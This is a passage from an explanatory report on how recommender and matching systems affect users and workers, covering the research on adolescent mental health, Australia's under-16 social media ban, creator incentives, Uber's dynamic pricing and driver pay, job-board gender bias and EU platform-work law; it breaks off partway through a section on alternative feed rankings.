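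Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used a model to estimate that 31% of social media use is due to self-control problems. They also found that people pay little attention to how habits form and only partly recognise their own lack of self-control, so many would not see a need for a limit on their use.

"Addiction" here is an economist's term, not a diagnosis. By the same estimate, people with perfect self-control would still keep more than two-thirds of their current use. The experiment varied payments and limits but not the feed, so it can't show how much of the habit comes from ranking. That question matters in the courts, where Meta and Google were found liable in a March 2026 case for designing addictive platforms (Brookings, 2026).

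*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, in which people stay because everyone else does, even if they have no problem with self-control. Suppose being on TikTok while all your friends are on it is worth −$10 a month to you, and being off it while they are on it is worth −$60. You would have to be paid $50 a month to leave by yourself. But if nobody being on it is worth $0 to you, you would pay $10 a month for everyone to leave, including you.

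In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues report experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, who made choices with real money at stake. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most others on their campus would also leave, students were on average willing to pay to give up the apps. Students without accounts would pay $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram. In all, 57% would rather live in a world without TikTok and 58% in one without Instagram.

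A student in the trap comes back every day, so retention doesn't prove value here either. Experiments on individuals may also understate what a group would gain by leaving together, because someone who leaves alone still misses what their friends are doing online. The college study avoided this limitation by measuring the effects of a network's arrival on a whole campus.

### The dispute over adolescents

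The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case against social media in his book *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He and his colleague Zachary Rausch restate it in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026) as two separate claims. They argue that social media is unsafe for teenagers today and that it caused the rise in mental illness among the young in the 2010s, but they regard the second claim as harder to prove.

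Haidt and Rausch's case that the product is dangerous includes direct harms, such as cyberbullying, sexual extortion and contact with predators, as well as depression. This part of their argument doesn't depend on the evidence about depression. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that such harms reach millions of adolescents a year.

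Haidt and Rausch rely partly on young people's own reports to argue that social media contributes to depression and anxiety. In a 2024 American survey, a quarter of teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health, and half said it hurt their sleep. Many also reported benefits, such as feeling more connected to friends, but Haidt and Rausch reply that teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. They also cite surveys that follow people over time, experiments and events such as Facebook's spread through colleges to argue that social media causes the harm, especially among people who use it for five or more hours a day.

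They ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, whether harm is more likely than not, because they think wrongly restricting social media would do much less damage than wrongly leaving it alone. Children would wait a few years for an account if governments restricted it and it turned out to be safe, but millions of children would suffer if it was dangerous and governments did nothing.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has studied adolescents for two decades, reviewed Haidt's book in *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024). She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She argues that studies following people over time tend to show that young people with mental health problems go on to use social media more, or differently, and not that social media use leads to the problems. She also cites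 a study of 72 countries that found no consistent link between the spread of social media and wellbeing.

Odgers wants considerable reform of the platforms, including stricter moderation and algorithms that take account of a user's age. But she worries that Haidt's story could draw attention away from the real causes of a crisis she agrees is happening. She also expects bans to be ineffective or to backfire, so she would not accept that a mistaken restriction does little harm.

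In 2019 the psychologist Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. The figure covers all kinds of screen use, and even one this small is compatible with harm to a minority. If social media made one adolescent in ten worse off by 0.2 SD and left the others alone, it would explain about 0.36% of the variation.

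In later research in Britain, Orben looked for such a minority by age and found that the link between girls' social media use and their later life satisfaction was strongest at 11 to 13. In a study that followed about 1,200 children in Melbourne, social media use predicted small increases in later mental health problems between the ages of 12 and 18, most strongly for girls of 12 and 13, according to EducationHQ's *Social media most harmful for younger adolescents, landmark study reveals*. These results are evidence against the claim that distress leads to social media use but never the reverse. But children who start using social media heavily at 12 may differ from their classmates in ways that surveys don't measure, such as how closely anyone looks after them.

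The historical claim is harder to defend. Haidt and Rausch point out that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell in 40 of 47 countries between 2015 and 2018. Helliwell and colleagues find that, over a longer period, young people's wellbeing has fallen only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, although young people elsewhere use social media about as much. They still think heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries. Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, argues that graphs of rising distress often start at a convenient year, and that such trends rise and fall without any clear cause.

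Social media may do more damage where teenagers have little other support. Helliwell and colleagues found that, for girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was associated with four times as large a gain in life satisfaction as moving from high to low social media use. This is also a correlation, so it does not show what a policy would achieve, but it fits Odgers's complaint about which causes get attention.

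### Australia's ban

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring ten platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. In principle, this is the collective exit that the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study wanted, but so far it has mostly shown how hard it is to get people to leave.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator's official evaluation, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the ban and again about three months after it began. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing did not change, and 65.4% of the children said the law had had no impact on them.

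The evaluation provides almost no evidence about whether social media harms children. Suppose losing an account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.2 SD, which would be a large effect compared with those in the deactivation experiments. If one child in ten lost an account, the average would rise by 0.02 SD, far too small a change for a survey of 803 children to detect. The evaluation also has no comparison group, and its two surveys took place at different points in the school year.

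Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and compared social media use just under and just over age 16, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. They found no clear jump in use at the 16th birthday, and more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

But the study was small. Its planned sample was only large enough to detect a difference in daily use of 45 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a difference of 10. Outside the narrow comparison at 16, there are signs of a possible effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. Looking for a jump at 16 is also a poor way to measure collective change, because a girl who has just turned 16 has many friends who haven't.

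More recent figures look similar. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reported that in July 2026, 105 of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 said they had kept or created a social media account since the ban. Their daily use was about the same as that of a different group surveyed in early 2024.

Two of eSafety's smaller findings may matter more in the long run. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, so the pressure that keeps children on social media may have eased slightly even before many had left. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Children may have started hiding their use, which is the kind of backfiring Odgers had in mind, or parents may have assumed that the law was working.

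The law restricts accounts, but children can still watch some public videos without one. If platforms enforced the law strictly, it would do more to stop recommenders from building a long history of each child than to stop children from watching. Researchers could then learn something about the feedback loop, provided that platforms didn't find another way to recognise the same child.

### Does the ranking add anything?

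Few experiments have changed people's feeds and measured how they felt. In 2012 Facebook ran a week-long experiment on about 689,000 users. When it hid some positive posts from one group, their own posts contained about one fewer positive word per thousand. The words people post are a poor guide to their mood, but the study showed no sign of a large effect. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching between the algorithmic and chronological feeds had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and neither did the new rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Piccardi and colleagues found that hiding hostile posts made people less angry and sad, but only while they were using the feed.

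These experiments mostly changed how much political or hostile content adults saw, whereas the worry about adolescents concerns content about diets, bodies and self-harm. The finding that adults felt no worse after seven weeks of X's ranked feed is therefore weak evidence about how TikTok affects 13-year-olds.

Comparisons between platforms suggest that the type of feed matters. Helliwell and colleagues report that in Latin America, using platforms built for keeping in touch is associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms driven by algorithmically chosen content tends to be associated with less. But the algorithmic platforms also have more influencers and more pictures for users to compare themselves with, and unhappy people may prefer these platforms. In a survey that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished TikTok had never been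 invented, but only 15% said the same of YouTube. YouTube also depends heavily on recommendations, so they can't be the only reason people regret TikTok.

Audits address the worry about adolescents more directly. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13 and used them to pause on and like videos about body image and mental health. The first video about suicide appeared after 2.6 minutes and the first about eating disorders within eight minutes. The group did not separate videos that encourage such behaviour from videos about recovery, so the figures are hard to interpret.

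Amnesty International's 2023 audit of TikTok compared accounts that had signalled an interest in mental health with accounts that had not. After five to six hours, almost half the videos shown to the first group were potentially harmful, about ten times as many as for the second. So lingering on this material quickly brings more of it. But like other audits with automated accounts, this one can't show how much of it a real teenager would watch or how it would affect them.

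### When distress trains the feed

If distressed teenagers use social media differently, as Odgers argues, a recommender will learn from that behaviour and show them different content. Reverse causation, which is usually cited in defence of social media, is therefore also half of a feedback loop. Whether this matters depends on how the content affects the teenagers.

Suppose that each SD of extra distress leads a feed to show someone *a* SD more harmful content, and each SD more of such content adds *b* SD of distress. If an argument at home raises distress by 1 SD, the distress changes the feed, the feed adds to the distress, and so on round. As long as *ab* is below 1, the total settles at

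$$\frac{1}{1-ab}$$

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, the total is 1.03, so the loop adds 3% to the original upset, too little for a survey to detect. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, the total is 1.92, so the loop nearly doubles the original upset. These numbers are invented, but they show how Odgers could be right about most adolescents while a few are in danger. The audits suggest that *a* can be large for someone who lingers, but nobody has a good estimate of *b* for the teenagers who do.

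Surveys can't easily show whether feeds harm mental health. In an internal Instagram survey of 50,590 users, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. The ranking may have put those posts in their feeds, or their friends may have posted them. Girls who already felt bad may also have been more upset by ordinary holiday photos.

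### Randomising the feed for adolescents

No platform has published the experiment that would help most. It would randomly assign adolescents to different feed rankings and follow their mental health for a year or more, using diagnostic interviews and records of self-harm as well as questionnaires.

To test whether feeds harm mental health, researchers could compare three groups. One would keep the usual feed. A second would get the same ranking, except that it would ignore how long people watched videos about dieting, self-harm or low mood, so lingering on one would not bring more. The difference in mental health between these two groups would measure the effect of the feedback loop for the content that matters most. A third group would get a chronological feed of accounts they follow, to test the ranking as a whole. Because people spend less time on chronological feeds, researchers should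 also give a random half of each group a daily time limit, to separate the effect of changing the feed from the effect of using it less.

If a safer ranking cut the share of adolescents who develop depression in a year from 5% to 4.5%, such a trial would need about 28,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among adolescents who already linger on this kind of material, the risk might be 20% and the ranking might cut it to 16%, in which case about 1,450 in each group would be enough. Starting with these adolescents would cost less and would test the claim where it is most likely to be true.

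It would be wrong to give teenagers a feed that researchers expect to be worse than their current one. The trial would avoid this by comparing the usual feed with versions intended to be safer. Clinicians independent of the company would monitor the results as they came in. They could contact any participant in danger and move everyone to the safer feed as soon as the difference was clear.

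## What recommenders and matching systems do to work

A platform's software affects the income of people who earn their living through it, as well as what they see. Creators, musicians and journalists rely on feeds for an audience. Drivers and couriers get their work from systems that assign trips and often set the pay. Job seekers see vacancies in an order that may depend on where they have already applied.

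The feedback loop differs for each group. Creators change what they make to suit the ranking. Drivers' decisions to accept or refuse can affect what the app offers them next, and job seekers' applications can affect which vacancies they see. The drivers' case is the clearest example of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price or rate work, or to discipline workers. In all three cases, it is easier to show that the system affects people's work than that the feedback loop does.

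### A game for exposure

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, treat creators as players in a game whose only prize is exposure. The recommender turns each user into a list of numbers *c* and each item into a list *s*, much as X's search for candidate posts does, and predicts a better match the more closely the two line up. Creators choose *s*. With *n* creators, the chance that a user sees creator *i*'s item is

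$$p_i(c)=\frac{e^{\langle c,\,s_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\langle c,\,s_j\rangle/\tau}}$$

Here ⟨*c*, *s*⟩ is the match score, and *τ* controls how widely the platform spreads exposure. When *τ* is near zero, users see almost only their best match. A higher *τ* means weaker matches are shown more often, as happens when a platform shows people unfamiliar items to learn about them. Each creator tries to maximise their average chance of being shown across all users. The game is in equilibrium when no creator can gain by changing only their own work.

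In a hypothetical audience, half are jazz fans (1, 0) and half are pop fans (0, 1). Four musicians all play the same blend of the two, (0.71, 0.71), so each gets 25% of the exposure. One of them considers switching to pure jazz.

| How widely the platform spreads exposure | Jazz fans' exposure | Pop fans' exposure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly (*τ* = 0.1) | 86% | about 0% | 43% |
| Widely (*τ* = 1) | 31% | 14% | 22.5% |

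If the platform concentrates exposure, the musician gains by switching to jazz. The others then have a reason to specialise too, and once there are two jazz and two pop musicians, anyone who went back to the blend would get less than 4%. If the platform spreads exposure widely, switching would gain the musician six percentage points among jazz fans but lose eleven among pop fans, so everyone keeps playing the blend.

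Hron and colleagues prove a general version of this. With enough spreading, having all creators make the same item, aimed at the average user, is close to an equilibrium. This is surprising because showing people unfamiliar items is a common way to give niche creators a chance. With little spreading, there may be no equilibrium in which each creator settles on one kind of item, so creators could keep changing what they make indefinitely.

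They also fitted standard recommenders to film ratings from 943 people and listening records from 13,698, then let 10 or 100 simulated creators adjust their work step by step. The creators converged at high values of *τ*, as the theory predicts. In the film data, where 71% of users were men, a more detailed recommender gave creators more reason to make films that appealed to men.

The model covers only half of the loop, because the creators adapt to a recommender that never retrains on what they make. It also assumes that creators know exactly how the system will treat their work and are all equally able to make anything. A real jazz pianist can't become a pop producer whenever a setting changes. The model is best read as a warning that a technical choice can change what creators make in ways the system's designers might not expect.

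*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that is funded by advertising and uses exposure to motivate creators. In the model, the platform does best by recommending some items that viewers would be better off not seeing, because the exposure encourages their creators to produce more. Exposure also has an "attention cliff", where a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the size of a creator's audience.

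### Income, exhaustion and what creators make

Hron and colleagues note that most YouTube creators don't earn much and that a few popular ones attract most of the traffic, though the traffic study they cite dates from 2008. Ranking isn't necessarily the cause of this inequality. Hits also spread by word of mouth, and in Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network, attention was much less unequal when strangers' posts appeared newest first, but it was still unequal.

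The evidence on burnout is weaker still. Creators often complain that they can't take a holiday because the algorithm will then show their posts to fewer people. That may be true, but a chronological feed also rewards constant posting, since each post sinks as other people publish theirs. Creators are also self-employed with unpredictable incomes, which is tiring in any trade. To find out how much the ranking adds to burnout, researchers would have to compare similar creators under different rankings.

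There is better evidence that ranking changes what people make. Political parties told Facebook that they had become more negative after its 2018 ranking change, and ordinary Twitter users learned to express more outrage when others rewarded it. Journalists also have reason to adapt, because Gauthier and colleagues found far fewer posts from news organisations in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. A newsroom could respond by writing more provocative posts or by leaving X, but the experiment doesn't show which is more common.

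### Musicians and machine-made tracks

Generative AI lets people make content for a recommender at almost no cost. Someone can upload thousands of music tracks, see which ones get played, and make more like them, without having to work out what the system tends to recommend.

The supply of AI-generated music has grown quickly on the streaming service Deezer. The company reported receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026 (*AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). By October it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026).

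Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It removed more than 42 million of them from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Listeners can still find them by searching, but before the end of 2026 will be able to hide them from search results.

AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning the play counts had been manipulated. Deezer pays no royalties on manipulated streams it detects. If the 85% still holds, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks make up about 0.15–0.45% of all streams, so they take very little money from human musicians on this service. However, a forecast by the authors' rights body CISAC and the consultancy PMP Strategy, to which Deezer contributed, puts nearly 25% of creators' revenues at risk by 2028.

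Deezer credits its own measures for the low share of listening that goes to AI-generated tracks. That is plausible, but new tracks by unknown artists rarely get many plays anyway. A fair test would recommend AI-generated tracks to a random group of listeners and compare what they play with what other listeners play without those recommendations.

A recommender trained only on engagement might never have excluded these tracks. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned from Ipsos, 97% failed a blind test in which they heard two AI-generated songs and one human one. If listeners can't hear the difference, their plays and skips are unlikely to reveal it. Yet 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI-generated music. They care who made a song as well as how it sounds, and a log of plays doesn't record that preference.

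### What Uber's pricing change did to drivers

In its early years in the UK, Uber based fares on time and distance and kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the country by the summer. Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors it doesn't disclose. Drivers can't see the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger.

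*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines how pay changed, using the records of 258 UK drivers, which cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. To get the records, the Oxford researchers used people's right under data-protection law to obtain data about themselves. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

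Drivers' hourly pay depends heavily on which hours are counted. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. A UK employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and available for work, and the Supreme Court upheld its view in 2021. The table shows average pay, adjusted for inflation, before costs such as fuel and insurance.

| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
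|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time going to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The share of drivers' time that earned money (the first row divided by the second) fell from about 60% to 53%. If it had stayed at 60%, pay for all available time would have fallen only to about £21.50, so roughly four-fifths of the drop in pay came from longer waits between trips. Waiting depends on how many drivers and passengers there are as well as on how Uber prices trips, so the longer waits may not be due to the algorithm alone. Drivers who took part in the research blamed a recruitment drive, which one of them said had put 10,000 more drivers on the road.

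The averages also hide differences between drivers. Among the 114 with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues found that the two groups had similar pay before the change and that their pay then diverged. But they had grouped drivers by how their pay changed, so some divergence was inevitable. Calacci and Pentland had earlier found similarly uneven effects when the American delivery platform Shipt changed its pay algorithm.

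### Uber's share of the fare

Uber's average share of each fare stayed at 25%, as the company says, but the median rose to 29%. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Binns and colleagues found that Uber takes a bigger share of expensive trips, which can bring in more money even if its average share per trip stays the same. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. A flat 25% would have given it £12.50.

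Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber keeps for each hour a driver spends on trips, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. This comparison is less reliable than the one for pay. A change in Uber's records left a gap of about a year before dynamic pricing began, so the lower figure comes from January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic. UK prices also rose sharply between the two periods, which could explain much of the increase if the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

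Drivers complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. Binns and colleagues tested this by training models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay in a later year. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. Models trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well (0.84), but models trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 pay (−54). Models trained on 2023 trips then predicted 2024 pay well (0.89).

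Pay under dynamic pricing therefore follows a different pattern from the one drivers had learned. Drivers may be able to learn the new pattern, but the models used over 60 facts about each trip, pooled across many drivers, and no single driver has that much information. The failure in 2023 is also odd, because models trained on trips from 2017 did fairly well in 2023 (0.79). Part of the problem may lie in the 2022 data.

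The drivers had all volunteered through a campaigning organisation, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. Binns and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes at the time, such as shifts in passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers. The study is good evidence that this group of drivers ended up worse off, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm was the cause.

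### Flexibility and waiting

Uber told the BBC that its high shares of some fares were "not the case when averaged out over the week". The mean share of 25% supports this, but it does not show who gains most from the expensive trips.

Ride-hailing companies also argue that drivers choose their own hours, and that prices that respond to demand bring cars to passengers sooner. Both benefits are real. Someone caring for a child may value the freedom to stop work at any moment more than a higher but fixed wage, and passengers get cars faster when more idle drivers are nearby.

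But passengers' shorter waits depend partly on drivers waiting longer. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the study spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so it can shorten passengers' waits by recruiting more drivers at little cost. "They have no cost, but we have cost", one driver told Binns and colleagues. Some drivers wanted Uber to use its demand forecasts to suggest which hours to work, which could reduce waiting without imposing fixed shifts.

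### Could accepting a low offer lower the next one?

The legal scholar Veena Dubal argues that data-driven pay lets a company pay people different hourly wages for much the same work. She calls the result the "algorithmic gamblification" of work, because drivers keep taking trips without knowing what the next one will pay. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company wanted to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. This shows that Uber intended to match particular trips to particular drivers, but not that it pays less to drivers it expects to accept less.

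Here is how such a loop could work, as a hypothesis. A passenger will pay £16 for a trip, and the platform can offer the driver £12 or £10. It wants to maximise the chance that the driver accepts multiplied by what it keeps:

- At £12, it expects the driver to accept 90% of the time, so the offer is worth 0.9 × £4 = £3.60.
- At £10, it expects the driver to accept 50% of the time, so the offer is worth 0.5 × £6 = £3.00.

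The platform offers £12 a trip. After a bad week, the driver needs to pay the rent and accepts several trial offers of £10. The estimated chance of the driver accepting £10 rises to 80%, which makes that offer worth £4.80 to the platform. The platform switches to the lower offer, as it would at any estimate above 60%, and the driver earns £2 less per trip for the same trips.

The driver might recover by refusing £10 until the estimate falls. That works only if drivers are scarce, because otherwise the platform can send the trip to a nearby driver who will take £10. The loop can also occur without individual profiles. If the system learns one acceptance rate for everyone in an area, each driver who accepts a low offer slightly reduces what the others get.

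Nobody has shown that Uber's system does this. Drivers told Binns and colleagues that they suspected the app of sending fewer trips to people who had just refused some. That would be a different loop, but it would also push drivers to accept bad offers. In the data, drivers whose hourly pay didn't fall after dynamic pricing began had slightly higher acceptance rates than those whose pay did. The simplest version of the hypothesis predicts the opposite, but this result doesn't refute it, since drivers who get better offers naturally accept more of them.

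Uncertainty about the rules can affect workers even without such a loop. The management scholar Hatim Rahman spent more than three years studying a platform for freelancers that had begun to score them with a secret formula. Some freelancers experimented to find out what raised their scores. Others used the platform less because they feared that another job would lower a score they depended on. Rahman calls this an "invisible cage", in which people know they are being judged but can't tell what the criteria are or when they will change. He relied mainly on interviews and observation, so he can explain how people reacted to the scores but can't say how much income they lost.

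### Vacancies for men and women

Recommenders also affect who finds out about a job. If a site shows men and women different vacancies, they will apply for different jobs, and an observer could mistake this for a difference in what they want.

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, tested for gender bias on China's four largest job boards, which have over 100 million active job seekers a month. They created 2,240 fictitious profiles in pairs that were identical except for gender and a matching name. They recorded the jobs recommended to each profile as soon as the profile was published. Every two weeks, they logged in to each profile and applied to its top ten recommendations, three times in all. Because every profile followed the same routine, any difference between the jobs shown to men and women had to come from the job board or its recruiters rather than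 from the applicants' choices.

On average, 87.6% of the jobs shown to each pair were the same. Among the rest, jobs shown only to men paid 1.54% more than jobs shown only to women, so the gap across all recommendations was about 0.2%. Women also saw jobs that required 0.9% less experience. The descriptions of those jobs contained 0.07 standard deviations more stereotypically female language, such as requests for patience, carefulness or an attractive appearance.

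Most of these gaps appeared before the profiles had done anything, so a feedback loop involving those profiles can't have caused them, though the systems could have learned them from earlier users. Since each pair differed only in gender, the boards must have been using gender to choose jobs, which Chinese law allows.

Over the following weeks, the share of jobs that only one member of a pair saw rose from 9.7% to 17.6%. Of the six job characteristics that Zhang and Kuhn tracked, only stereotypically female language showed a clear trend. The gap on that measure grew from about 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations, counting the jobs both profiles saw. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, and the boards may have learned from the profiles' applications or from which profiles recruiters looked at.

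The evidence points somewhat more towards recruiters. The largest increase came in the first two weeks, before the profiles had applied for anything, and pairs that recruiters viewed more often went on to have larger gaps. When Zhang and Kuhn compared recommendations from just before and just after a batch of applications, leaving recruiters no time to react, none of the six gaps grew significantly, but that test could easily have missed a small effect.

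These differences are small, and smaller than many people would expect. But the profiles all named a narrow occupation and industry, so the audit couldn't detect a system that steers women out of engineering altogether. Real applicants would also differ from the fictitious ones. The board might stop making stereotyped suggestions to a woman who ignores them and make more to one who follows them.

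### A recommender that helps people change jobs

The best evidence that a recommender can help people at work comes from LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature, which suggests contacts rather than vacancies. In experiments in 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the feature for more than 20 million people, so that some formed a larger number of close connections and others a larger number of distant ones. During the study period, members made about two billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

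Sociologists have long argued that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work, because friends tend to know about the same openings. In ordinary data on job changes, people more often followed their close contacts to a new employer, but the experiments showed that this correlation was misleading. Adding a moderately weak tie did most to increase the chance that someone would later join the contact's employer. The benefit rose with the number of shared connections up to about ten, then fell. When tie strength was measured by how often two people messaged each other, the weakest ties helped most.

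Weak ties led to more job applications in industries that rely heavily on software, while strong ties led to more in some less digital industries.

LinkedIn's feature partly predicts whether two people will interact once connected. If LinkedIn ranked by that prediction alone, it would probably suggest close contacts, who lead to more messages but fewer job moves. This would be another case where maximising engagement fails to give people what they want from a service.

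The experiments compare versions of a recommender, so they don't show what would happen without one. They also don't establish whether people's new jobs were better paid, or whether the jobs members got through new contacts would otherwise have gone to someone else. They test the effect of changing recommendations, rather than the effect of a model that keeps learning from its users.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

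EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Platform Work Directive into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

Under the directive's main provision, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The blog post *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026) reports that national governments adopted the directive in October 2024 after nearly three years of negotiation, with only Germany abstaining.

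The directive also regulates algorithmic management. According to the Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers have the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it.

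In the £10 example, employee status would normally entitle drivers to a minimum wage, which would limit how far offers could fall. The right to information could help drivers find out whether the system uses their past acceptances, but knowing this wouldn't by itself raise anyone's pay. A reviewer who looks at one £10 offer may see nothing wrong with it, because the problem would show up only across many offers and many drivers. The drivers in the Oxford study will get none of these rights, because the UK is no longer in the EU.

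Most EU workers don't have them yet either. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating bills, and France was still drafting one. Two days later, Stawiska (2026) reported four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The fourth is probably Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three among the article's topics in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

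Hungary and Poland are among the countries that missed the deadline, according to Haász and Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026). Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had asked the government to draft a bill in time. The Bundesrat and the legal scholars Bronowicka and Kocher, in *Employees without Employers* (2026), see subcontracting as a particular problem in food delivery, because a rider may work for an intermediary rather than for the platform whose app directs them. Both favour requiring platforms to employ riders directly.

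Countries that are late to make the directive national law risk fines. Until they do, their workers generally can't enforce it against a private company. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing protections when they pass the national law, according to Stawiska. Researchers could use the staggered timing to compare pay and waiting times in countries that have passed such laws with those in countries that haven't, though the early countries may differ in other ways.

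### Records that only the platforms hold

Apart from LinkedIn's experiments, almost none of this evidence comes from randomly changing a system that people depend on for work. The studies of drivers lack a comparison group, and the game for creators doesn't include real creators.

The most useful data on drivers would be a log of every offer they received, including those they refused, with the pay, the passenger's fare and the number of other drivers nearby. Researchers could then look for cases in which a driver missed an offer by accident, for example because the phone had lost its signal. If the system learns from refusals, the next offers should change even though the driver hadn't meant to refuse. Accidental acceptances would be harder to find, so testing whether accepting low offers leads to lower ones would take an experiment. A company could stop its pricing system from using drivers'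 acceptance histories in a random half of its cities. It would have to randomise cities rather than drivers, because drivers in the same city compete for the same trips.

Creators are harder to study, as Hron and colleagues point out. A platform can't easily give a random half of them a different ranking without also restricting who sees their work, and creators may take months to adapt. The platform could instead introduce a ranking change in one category or language at a time, in random order. If it also published how earnings were distributed before and after each change, and surveyed creators about their hours and exhaustion, outsiders could see whether the change had affected creators' work as well as the feed.

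A job board could randomly assign new users either to recommendations based only on their profile or to ones that also learn from their applications and recruiters' reactions. Payroll or tax records would show what each group earned two years later. To find out whether better matches help workers overall, rather than just shifting the same vacancies between applicants, the board would have to randomise whole local labour markets and follow everyone looking for work in them, including people who had never used the site.

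## Can new ranking rules or laws reduce the harm?

Remedies can either change what a feed's ranking rewards or limit how long, at what hours and from what age people use the feed. Researchers have mostly tested changes to the ranking, while American courts and state governments have mostly obtained limits on use. Platforms are therefore about to introduce remedies that have been tested less than changes to the ranking.

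### Bridging

Bridging ranks content higher when people on opposing sides value it. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans would like a post mocking a Republican senator, while 30% of each would like a post about a flood rescue. In an evenly split audience, 32% of people would like the mocking post and 30% the rescue post, so a ranking by predicted likes puts the mocking post first. A bridging ranking could instead score each post by the percentage of likes in whichever party likes it less. The rescue post would then rank first, with 30% against 4%.

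X uses a version of this idea in Community Notes, its system of reader-written corrections. A note appears under a post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

Ranking software can also score posts for qualities that are supposed to bridge divides, such as curiosity or compassion. This is easier to apply to new posts, but the software may detect the wrong thing. One team had to drop a "nuance" classifier because it mostly picked out long comments.

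### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest independent test of alternative rankings so far, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They tested five rankings, two they chose themselves and three from a competition among researchers.

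Participants installed a browser extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the posts the platform had picked to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page displayed them. The control group's feeds also went through the server but were left unchanged. The server returned every feed after half a second so that all groups had the same delay.

| Ranking | What it did | Fall in affective polarization |
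|---|---|---|
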